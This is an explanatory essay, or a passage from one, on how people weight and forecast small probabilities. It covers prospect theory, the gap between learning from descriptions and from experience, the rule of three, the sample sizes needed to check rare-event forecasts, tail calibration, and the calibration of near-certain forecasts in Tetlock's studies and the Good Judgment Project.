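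When researchers have only the numerical answers, they can try to correct the overall distribution. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, consider how to redistribute the excess answers at 50%. This may give a better picture of what the group believes, if the people who wrote 50% resemble the others. Researchers still wouldn't know whether a particular person who wrote 50% would have said 1% or 0.1% after thinking about it.

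## When rare outcomes are overweighted and when they are neglected

A person can know exactly how likely an outcome is and still act as if it were more or less likely. Psychologists and economists describe such choices with probability weighting, which gives each outcome a weight that measures how strongly it influences the choice. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) explain in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that researchers infer these weights from people's choices. The weights needn't match the probabilities people would state if asked.

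### The weighting function

Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. The theory includes probability weighting, in which people give low probabilities too much weight and other probabilities too little. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that this may be one reason both insurance and gambling appeal to people.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured the weights by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, although the gamble pays only $2 on average. The median student valued a 99% chance of winning $200 at $188, which is $10 less than its average payout.

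They described the weights with the function

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1−p)^c)^(1/c),

where p is the stated probability. If c is 1, the weight equals the probability. The students' choices gave a median c of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, p^c is 0.0603 and (1−p)^c is 0.9939. Their sum is 1.0541, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives a weight of about 5.5%.

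| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 77% |

The tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% shrinks to a little under fourfold for gains and a little under fivefold for losses. This resembles the compression in the log-odds model of judged probabilities, but these students didn't have to estimate any probabilities, because the experimenters told them each one.

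The same function implies that people are more sensitive to a change of a given number of percentage points near zero. Raising the chance of a gain from 0.1% to 1% adds about four points to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 50.9% adds less than half a point. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Prelec in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When both options came with a further 32% chance of $20,000, most people preferred the one that included the $30,000 prize. The extra percentage point mattered more when it doubled a 1% chance than when it raised the chance of winning something from 33% to 34%.

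The figures for 0.1% are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman say their function fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%, and they tested nothing below 1%. Even at 1% they had only four gambles, and the answers were erratic. Doubling the prize from $200 to $400 raised the median value of the gamble from $10 to $12, whereas doubling a possible loss from $200 to $400 raised the amount students would pay to avoid it from $3 to $14. Tversky and Kahneman warn that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". So prospect theory doesn't predict whether someone who faces a 0.1% risk will overreact to it or ignore it.

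### Description and experience

How people learn about a risk seems to matter. Parents who look up a common childhood vaccine can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same statistic but has also vaccinated many children, probably without seeing a seizure. Hertwig and colleagues suggest this difference may be why doctors and parents sometimes disagree.

They tested the idea on 100 students in Israel, using six pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which produced a random payoff from one of the gambles. These students could press the buttons as often as they liked without winning or losing anything, and then chose one gamble to play for money.

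In one problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had tried the buttons. In another, they chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 points, the rarest outcome in the experiment, and a 25% chance of 3 points. The chance of 32 points was chosen by 64% of those who read the description but only 12% of those who had tried the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if rare outcomes mattered less to people who learned from experience.

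Much of the explanation is that these students had seen very few outcomes, with a median of 15 presses for both buttons together. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% outcome has a 60% chance of never seeing it. If she does see it, it makes up at least 10% of her draws, at least twice its true share. The observed frequency is correct when averaged over many people, but most people see the rare outcome too seldom and a minority see it too often. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

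The outcomes students saw affected their choices. When the rare outcome was a prize, they chose the gamble that offered it 23% of the time if they had seen the prize less often than expected, and 58% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected.

Later experiments found a smaller difference. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined over 70,000 choices made by more than 6,000 people. The gap between description and experience averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and much smaller when both options were gambles. When people could decide how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

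### When the sample is representative

According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar objected that the gap might come from sampling error and not from a different way of weighting what people have seen. If sampling error were the whole explanation, the gap would disappear once people saw each outcome in proportion to its probability.

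Several experimenters have reduced or removed the sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times or by controlling the draws so that they match the true probabilities. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap in these experiments still averaged 14.8 points. Most of these experiments offered a gamble against a sure amount, where the gap is usually about 20 points, so 20 is a better baseline than the 9.7-point average in the wider data. By that measure, roughly three quarters of the gap remains, but this fraction is very uncertain because the individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points.

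Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases in which people happened to see outcomes at a rate within a tenth of the true one. Six problems had enough such cases, and the gap persisted in five. This is fairly good evidence that sampling error isn't the only cause, although it comes from just 690 choices.

The evidence is less clear that people underweight a rare outcome when they have seen it as often as its probability implies. Among the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting after experience and 14 found overweighting. Three more found overweighting, but less than after description, and the rest found neither or were inconclusive. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report that the gap consistently reversed once they controlled for biased samples, with experience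 producing the stronger overweighting.

The weight a researcher infers depends on the model used to infer it. Someone who has pressed the buttons can choose the one with the higher average payout without thinking about probabilities, but a researcher can still fit a weighting function to her choices. Wulff and colleagues found that people picked the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed at least one.

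Most of these studies also define "rare" loosely, as a probability of 20% or less. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap between choices from description and choices from experience grew as the outcome became rarer, at least when one option was a sure amount. But an experiment in which people draw twenty times provides very little evidence about outcomes with a probability of 0.1%, because 98% of participants will never see them.

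### Insurance against rare losses

Insurance experiments suggest that the average weight people give to a rare outcome may describe hardly any of them. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of the loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where bids fell into two clusters, with some people offering nothing and others offering far more than the expected loss of 4 cents.

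McClelland and colleagues then raised the possible loss to $40, kept the probability at 1% and ran 50 rounds. The bids remained split. Experience could hardly have corrected this, since 50 rounds at 1% pass without a loss about 60% of the time, and those who bid nothing would then have seen no reason to change.

When people split like this, their average response can be accurate even if no individual's is. Suppose 60 people out of 100 bid nothing to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other 40 bid $1. The average bid is 40 cents, which is exactly the expected loss. An economist who looked only at the average would conclude that the group weights a 1% chance at 1%, although 60 people gave it no weight and 40 weighted it at 2.5%.

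Those who bid nothing may be treating any probability below some threshold as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses (1977)* offered this as one of two explanations for why people in a series of laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The other was that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so a large loss seems less bad than its size suggests. Someone with a threshold of 2% would treat probabilities of 1% and 0.1% alike, but under the second explanation people could still respond to the difference.

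Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that a sensible person might ignore risks below some threshold because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. A homeowner who suspects that her flood risk is tiny may decide that studying flood maps isn't worth an afternoon, and go without insurance even when the price is favourable. But the effort of finding the probability can't explain why people bid nothing in a laboratory where the experimenter has told them the chance is 1%.

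The best-known explanation for overreaction is emotion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when an outcome arouses strong feelings, to think about how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Participants would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. If people barely respond to the difference between 1% and 99% when an outcome arouses strong feelings, they are unlikely to respond to the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

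Strong emotion plausibly explains overreaction to terrorism or nuclear accidents, but it doesn't explain the insurance bids well, because few people would have felt strongly about losing $4.

### The dispute over complexity

Economists have traditionally treated probability weights as part of a person's preferences. On this view, someone who pays $10 for a 1% chance of $200 likes long shots, and there is nothing to correct. A newer view is that she finds the gamble hard to value and overpays by mistake.

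Enke and Graeber (2023) support the newer view with a measure of what they call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether she has made the best decision for herself. They asked people to value gambles and then to say how sure they were of their answers. People who were less sure gave valuations that varied less with the probability, so they overpaid more for small chances and underpaid more for large ones. Making the problems more complicated also made valuations vary less with the probability. Enke and Graeber think that people who are unsure stay close to a middling answer and adjust too little for the probability.

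Random error may also contribute to the apparent overweighting of rare outcomes. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. People pricing a gamble worth $2 have more room to err upward than downward, as they do when estimating botulism deaths, so careless answers tend to raise the average price.

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared how people value gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, with how they value riskless "mirrors" of those gambles, such as 10% of $25 paid for certain. That mirror is worth exactly $2.50, so no attitude to risk can justify any other price. People made the same kinds of errors with mirrors as with gambles, often to the same degree, and those who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to make larger ones with gambles. Oprea concludes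 that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

His critics replied in 2025 that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and the critics say these participants produced the resemblance between gambles and mirrors. They also found that this group was five to ten times as likely as people in earlier studies to set prices that made no sense under any theory, such as a higher price for an option that was worse in every respect. Data Colada, a blog on research methods that publicised the criticism, notes that dozens and perhaps hundreds of studies have replicated the basic patterns of prospect theory. Both sides accept that these patterns exist but disagree about what causes them.

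Oprea answered that his critics had overestimated the confusion and relied too heavily on medians. In his analysis, the answers of participants who passed the comprehension questions were spread similarly to everyone else's and clearly tended toward the errors that prospect theory describes. A median can hide this tendency. If 55 people out of 100 price a mirror correctly and the other 45 all price it too high, the median is still correct. In his reply to Data Colada, he added that his paper doesn't reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and that economists have long been ambivalent about what the theory describes.

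Another critic accepted that riskless tasks can produce these patterns, but denied that this counts against probability weighting under risk. That seems logically right. A person could misprice mirrors because she is bad at fractions and misprice gambles because she likes long shots, although the correlation between the two errors makes a shared cause more likely. In 2026 economists were still arguing about which experimental methods can separate mistakes from preferences.

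### From choices to forecasts

The dispute matters for forecasting because a taste for long shots would affect only how people act on a probability, while difficulty in thinking about probabilities could affect their estimates. Enke and Graeber found that cognitive uncertainty was also associated with judgments that responded too little to the evidence, both when people updated their beliefs and when they forecast economic variables. This uncertainty may therefore be one reason judged probabilities are compressed.

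Small samples affect forecasts even more directly. According to Wulff and colleagues, the limited evidence available suggests that people have a reasonable sense of how often they have seen each outcome, at least when researchers average their answers. So someone who has never seen a rare event probably believes that it hardly ever happens, and will forecast accordingly. This error makes estimates of small probabilities too low, whereas compression makes them too high. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk. A forecaster can partly make up for short experience by consulting older records.

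The weights in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment and the bids for insurance are evidence only about decisions. They show how an official might respond to a forecast of 1%, but not whether a forecaster would have arrived at 1%. They also make betting odds harder to use as forecasts, since people who overweight long shots may overpay to bet on them.

Probability weighting could still distort a forecast if money depends on it. Suppose a forecaster must pay $100 times her Brier score, and she believes that an event has a 1% chance. If she weights this chance at 4%, as in the table, and otherwise cares only about the money, she will choose the forecast f that minimises 0.04(1−f)² + 0.96f². The minimum is at f = 4%, so she will report four times what she believes. If she believed the chance was 0.1%, she would report about 0.8%. The Brier score rewards honesty only in people who weight probabilities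 at face value, and an analyst who saw her forecasts would find it hard to tell this distortion from compressed beliefs. A forecaster who is paid a fixed fee does not have this reason to misreport her beliefs.

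## How many forecasts it takes to check a small probability

A long enough record will reveal any distortion in a forecaster's small probabilities, whatever its cause. The record has to be much longer than most people expect, and for many of the events people worry about, nobody could ever collect one long enough.

### When nothing has happened yet

Surgeons face a similar problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who had started to report keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A run of safe operations limits how large the risk can plausibly be, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero.

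If n independent events each have the same chance p, the chance that none of them happens is (1−p)^n. With 100 events and a true chance of 1%, this is 37%, so 100 forecasts without an event are weak evidence that the risk is below 1%. Statisticians usually rule out only values of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value solves (1−p)^n = 0.05, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact solution as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms of (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1−p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three.

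It therefore takes about 300 clean forecasts to support the claim "below 1%" (299 by the exact formula) and about 3,000 to support "below 0.1%" (2,995). According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect.

One event in n forecasts raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 forecasts with one event support only "below 1.6%". To show in 3,000 forecasts that a probability is no higher than 0.1%, a forecaster needs to see no events. If the true probability is exactly 0.1%, she can expect three events and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. The true probability would have to be about 1 in 4,300 for her to have an even chance of seeing none.

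The rule also gives an upper limit only for the underlying rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that it doesn't guarantee at most three events in a future sample. If the rate is 1%, the next 300 cases will contain three events on average, with a 35% chance of more than three.

### What the limit leaves out

The rule of three uses only the clean record, but people usually know something else about the risk. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably have expected the new one to be similar, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%.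 Using Bayes' rule to combine that expectation with the record of the 167 patients lowers the upper limit to 0.11%.

The two calculations use the same data, but their limits differ by a factor of 16. The doctor can't avoid the choice by starting from a supposedly neutral expectation, because Winkler and colleagues show that the standard neutral starting points give very different limits when no events have occurred. One gives a limit of 1.8%, and others give limits arbitrarily close to zero.

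They also object to treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate, because it can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper limit on the test's false positive rate implied about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while the best estimate of that rate implied about 5%.

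### Telling 0.1% from 1%

A forecaster's record can also include events, so a better test counts them and asks which probability they fit. Take 300 independent forecasts about events that all have a 0.1% chance or all have a 1% chance:

| Events that happen | Probability if the chance is 0.1% | Probability if the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 15% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 58% |

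Suppose an analyst checks 300 independent forecasts of events that all have the same probability, either 0.1% or 1%. She decides in advance to conclude "1%" if two or more of the events happen and "0.1%" otherwise. She will be wrong 3.7% of the time if the true probability is 0.1%, and about 20% of the time if it is 1%.

Almost all the information comes from the events. An event is ten times as likely if the true probability is 1% as it is if the true probability is 0.1%, while a non-event is only 1.009 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. It therefore takes about 254 non-events to offset the evidence from one event. This is why a record of 50 or 100 forecasts provides so little evidence about which of these probabilities is right, whether or not an event occurred.

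Hospitals that compare death rates have the same difficulty. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* describes a hospital where two of 42 pneumonia patients died, a rate of 4.8%, compared with the 2.1% expected from the patients' condition. With ordinary care, two or more of 42 such patients would die 21% of the time. If 20 of 420 patients had died, the rate would have been the same, but ordinary care would have led to 20 or more deaths only 0.06% of the time.

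### Closer probabilities and longer waits

The test of 0.1% against 1% is easy because the probabilities are so far apart. In 300 forecasts, an average of three events happen if the probability is 1% and six if it is 2%, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of three. To tell 1% from 2% with roughly the same error rates as in the easier test, the analyst needs about 960 forecasts and should conclude "2%" if 16 or more events happen. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes ten times as many forecasts, because the number required depends mostly on how many events they are expected to produce.

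A forecaster who gives one probability a year for a war between great powers would need 300 years to tell whether her 0.1% forecasts should have been 1%, and 960 years to distinguish 1% from 2%. If each forecast covers a century, as many forecasts of human extinction do, the 300-forecast test would take 30,000 years, during which both the forecaster and the world would change.

Asking about many places at once saves time. Yearly forecasts of coups in 150 countries add up to 300 in two years. But the calculations so far assume independent events, and coups, bank failures and wars tend to cluster.

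### When 300 forecasts count as three

The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as the recorded ones. It is often much smaller than the number recorded.

The number of forecasts can overstate the amount of evidence, most simply because people repeat forecasts. Someone who says every day for 300 days that a government has a 1% chance of falling by December has made 300 forecasts about one outcome. This is why Friedman and colleagues analysed their data by question.

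Shared causes weaken the test in a similar way and are harder to notice. Suppose each of 300 banks has about a 1% chance of failing in a given year, but nearly all of this risk comes from financial crises. A crisis happens one year in 50 and gives every bank a 45% chance of failing. In other years the chance is 0.1%. An analyst who applies the 300-forecast test to one year's results will nearly always see a calm year and conclude that the risk is 0.1%. She will detect the true rate of 1% less than 6% of the time, instead of the 80% she would achieve if the banks failed independently.

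If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation r, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (n−1)r). In this example r is about 0.4, so the 300 banks provide about as much evidence as two and a half independent ones.

When two forecasters predict the economy a year ahead every quarter, their forecasts overlap, and one shock can spoil several in a row. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a correction that can account for some of this when comparing the two. It adds the covariances between scores up to three quarters apart, which normally widens the margin of error. But an analyst has to estimate those covariances from the record, and a record of calm years contains no information about how failures cluster in a crisis.

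### A bin that looks calibrated

Since few people make 300 forecasts of exactly 0.1%, analysts put similar forecasts into one bin and compare the average forecast with how often the events happened. This can hide large errors. Here is an invented record of 2,000 forecasts, all in a bin labelled "under 1%":

| Subject | Forecasts | Stated chance | True chance | Events implied by the forecasts | Events expected |
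|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Strikes | 500 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 | 1 |
| Wars | 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1 | 4 |
| Whole bin | 2,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 | 10 |

The forecaster judged elections well, but she overestimated the probability of strikes by a factor of four and underestimated that of wars by the same factor. The bin as a whole is still perfectly calibrated because the two errors cancel. A government that relied on her record in this bin would badly underestimate the risk of war.

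*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. If someone shuffled the sales forecasts among the products, so that strawberries got the forecast for light bulbs, the average forecast would still match average sales.

Splitting the bin by subject can in principle reveal the error, but it leaves fewer forecasts in each group. Even with 500 independent forecasts about wars, the analyst will detect this forecaster's error only 57% of the time if she requires four or more wars to conclude that 0.2% is too low.

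### Judging forecasters after disasters

Most people judge forecasters by whether they predicted a disaster that happened, not by checking bins of forecasts. If an audience judges forecasts only after extreme events, forecasters do best by always predicting such events, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each made up of a predictable part and a larger random part. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. A second forecaster always predicted the long-run average of zero, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 times the outcomes' standard deviation to the perfect forecast.

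| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist has by far the worst score over all outcomes but the best score over the highest ones. The reversal is more extreme with yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 1% chance, and one person always says 1% while another always says 90%. On the ten or so events that happen, the person who says 1% has a Brier score of 0.98 and the person who says 90% has a score of 0.01. On all 1,000 events, their scores are about 0.01 and 0.80, respectively.

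The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time did best across all quarters, but the simplest model beat it when they scored only the quarters with very low growth. When they scored only the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd. They also cite Denrell and Fang's finding that, in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, those who did well on extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall.

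The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said, not by what happened, as tournament organisers already do. This is hard for the public, though. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the town. They were not finally acquitted until 2015. Tichy describes the opposite incentive for someone who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody remembers the forecast if the economy does well, but the forecaster gets television interviews and a book contract if a crisis comes.

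Even when every forecast is scored, a forecaster can win by luck in a quiet period. Lerch and colleagues tested scoring rules that put extra weight on extreme outcomes but were still proper, meaning that they rewarded honest forecasts. When all the outcomes were below the threshold for "extreme", the score depended only on how much probability each forecaster had given to outcomes above it, and the forecaster who had given them less won. Yes-or-no forecasts have the same weakness under any proper score, because someone who always says 0% beats someone who correctly says 0.1% as long as the event doesn't happen.

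### Newer tests

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) developed a test for forecasts of quantities, such as rainfall, where the extremes matter most. They start from a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. Outcomes fall in the far tail so rarely that a forecaster can misjudge it badly while barely worsening her expected score.

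A forecaster can pass an ordinary calibration check even if she always gives a 50% chance to something impossible. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the outcome is always between 0 and 1. The forecaster puts half of her probability on that range, then tosses a coin to decide whether the other half goes on values from −1 to 0 or from 1 to 2. She passes the check because her errors cancel out.

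Their test has two parts. First, an analyst picks a high threshold, counts the outcomes above it and divides by the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to exceeding it. This occurrence ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.9, the coin-tossing forecaster gives an average chance of 30% to outcomes that occur 10% of the time, so her ratio is one third. It falls further as the threshold rises. Second, the analyst checks whether the outcomes above the threshold exceeded it by as much as the forecaster expected.

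The second part partly addresses Taleb's complaint that yes-or-no forecasts leave out the size of a disaster. But both parts need outcomes above the threshold, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold must be low enough to leave sufficient data. Their illustrations use up to a million simulated outcomes. Only the occurrence ratio makes sense for a yes-or-no question. With 300 forecasts of 0.1%, the expected number of events is 0.3, so the ratio is 0 if nothing happens and at least 3.3 if something does. Even a perfect forecaster can't get a ratio close to 1.

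In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2024) use a Bayesian test of calibration that doesn't require bins. It uses the same straight line in log-odds that Zhang and Maloney fitted to people's distorted estimates. The test compares a model in which the forecasts need no correction with one that allows any slope and shift that would make them fit the outcomes better. It treats the two models as equally likely at the start, then uses the outcomes to calculate the probability that the forecaster is calibrated.

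That number is easier to understand than a confidence limit, but it doesn't make a record without events more informative. Applying their formula to 300 forecasts without a single event gives a probability of over 99% that a forecaster who always said 0.1% is calibrated, and about 94% for one who always said 1%. These figures are rough because the formula relies on a large-sample approximation. Still, both forecasters pass, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Guthrie and Franck point out that someone who gave the base rate every time would pass too.

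### Checks that don't need the event

Some forecasting errors can be found without waiting to see what happens. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to a nuclear war next year and also 0.1% to one in the next ten years, she must think that nearly all of the decade's risk falls in its first year. If she doesn't, at least one of her numbers is wrong, since a steady 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade. Analysts call this a test of coherence. It can catch careless forecasts, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate, because someone whose probabilities were all ten times too low could be just as coherent.

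The probability of a precursor takes far fewer forecasts to check than the probability of the rare event itself, because the precursor happens more often. A forecaster might put the chance of war between two countries at 0.1% a year because she thinks one of them has a 2% chance of mobilising its army and a mobilisation has a 5% chance of leading to war. If the true chance of mobilisation is 10%, there is a 75% chance that four or more of fifty independent forecasts like hers will be followed by a mobilisation, compared with a 1.8% chance if she is right. Correcting the 2% to 10% would raise her estimate for war to 0.5%, or higher if wars can also start without a mobilisation.

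The later steps in such a chain are harder to check. In the earlier reactor example, a thousand years of operation would include about 20 power cuts, and the backup generator would fail in only one of them. Engineers can instead start the generator 300 times and count the failures, although tests on dry days won't show whether it floods in storms. No such repeated test is possible for the step from mobilisation to war.

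Shorter-run questions can test whether a forecaster understands the forces behind a distant risk. Someone who puts the chance of a war in the next thirty years at 0.1% can also forecast next year's military spending, border incidents and arms talks, and build a record within a year or two. A poor record gives us less reason to trust her estimate for the war, but a good one isn't enough to confirm it, because the estimate also depends on how often tensions of that kind end in war, which the yearly questions don't test.

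## How forecasts near 0% and 100% have turned out

People who call something almost impossible or almost certain are usually right, but in most of the records researchers have checked, they were wrong far more often than their stated probabilities implied. Forecasts near 100% are also evidence about how people judge small probabilities, because someone who is 99% sure that a government will survive is also giving its fall a 1% chance.

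### Odds of a million to one

In *Knowing with certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people factual questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them give the probability that each answer was right. When people said they were 100% sure, they were wrong roughly 15% to 30% of the time.

Percentages leave little room near the top of the scale, so another experiment used odds. People said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds matched their accuracy fairly well up to about 3 to 1. At 100 to 1, they should have been wrong 1% of the time but were wrong 27% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were still wrong 10% to 15% of the time.

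People made fewer mistakes when they gave higher odds, so the odds carried some information. But the true odds of being right were about 2.7 to 1 for answers given at 100 to 1, and no better than about 9 to 1 for the most confident answers. Between these two groups, the true odds rose little more than threefold while the stated odds rose ten-thousandfold.

People may be bad at using odds. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report a forecasting experiment in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. But this can't fully explain people's overconfidence, since they were also overconfident when they answered in percentages. Fischhoff and colleagues gave participants a lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, but the participants still gave odds that were much too high. In another version,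 13 of 19 participants agreed to bet on answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, and all 13 would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

Recalling a fact differs from forecasting an event, though. Someone who is sure of a wrong fact has often misremembered it and has no sign of the mistake. A forecaster can at least look up how often similar events have happened.

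### Experts who saw little or no chance

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested experts' forecasts over almost twenty years. He gave the experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and had them divide ten points among the three (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Most of the forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead (*Long range subjective probability*, 2016).

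In a set of 82,361 forecasts by 284 experts, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen. These figures come from a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner.

The scale probably explains a little of this. Experts could answer only in whole points, so one who believed that an outcome had a 3% chance had to choose between 0% and 10%, and many would have chosen 0%. But if every zero stood for a belief of 5% or less, and those beliefs were accurate, no more than 5% of these events would have happened.

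### Certainty in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, little practice with probabilities and no prompt feedback. Moore, Swift and colleagues checked whether people did better in the Good Judgment Project, which offered all three (*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, 2017). They analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. They measured confidence in each forecast as the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome she thought most likely.

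Forecasters were very well calibrated overall. They were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time. They were less well calibrated near the top of the scale, where forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, this means outcomes given a 5% chance happened about 10% of the time.

Forecasts made with complete certainty did worse still, and were right only 84% of the time. Most questions had two possible outcomes, so these forecasts mostly gave 0% to things that happened about one time in six, which made a forecast of 0% less accurate than a forecast of 5%. Completely certain forecasts made up 7.8% of the total, or about 38,600, though the share was higher in the data that Friedman and colleagues used for their rounding study.

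Many of the worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened, when forecasters knew least. Moore and colleagues compare the forecasters to baseball players "swinging for the fences", who accept a high risk of striking out for the chance of a home run. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but some forecasters far down the leaderboard may have answered 0% as a gamble on reaching the top.

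An hour of training cut average overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people working alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those in teams. But in all four groups, accuracy fell off as confidence approached 100%. People with three years of experience in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one.

In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (2014), Satopää, Jensen and colleagues studied 166 yes-or-no questions from the project, each with at least 212 forecasters. On every question, at least one person forecast 0% and at least one forecast 100%, so somebody was certain and wrong. The group's combined forecasts, however, were too close to 50%.

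Both can be true because forecasters often know different things. If several people each have a separate reason to doubt that a coup will happen, their reasons together justify a lower probability than any one of them would give. Mellers and colleagues report that the project corrected for this by averaging the forecasts in log-odds, then multiplying the result by a number estimated from past questions. A number above 1 moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

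The choice of multiplier matters much more for small probabilities. If the average forecast is 30%, multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 gives 22%, and multiplying by 2 gives 16%. If the average is 5%, the same multipliers give 1.2% and 0.28%, which differ by a factor of four. An analyst who estimates the multiplier from questions with moderate probabilities could easily be wrong by that much about a rare event.

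### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government reports on the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, using nine probability levels, the lowest being 0%, 10% and 25%.

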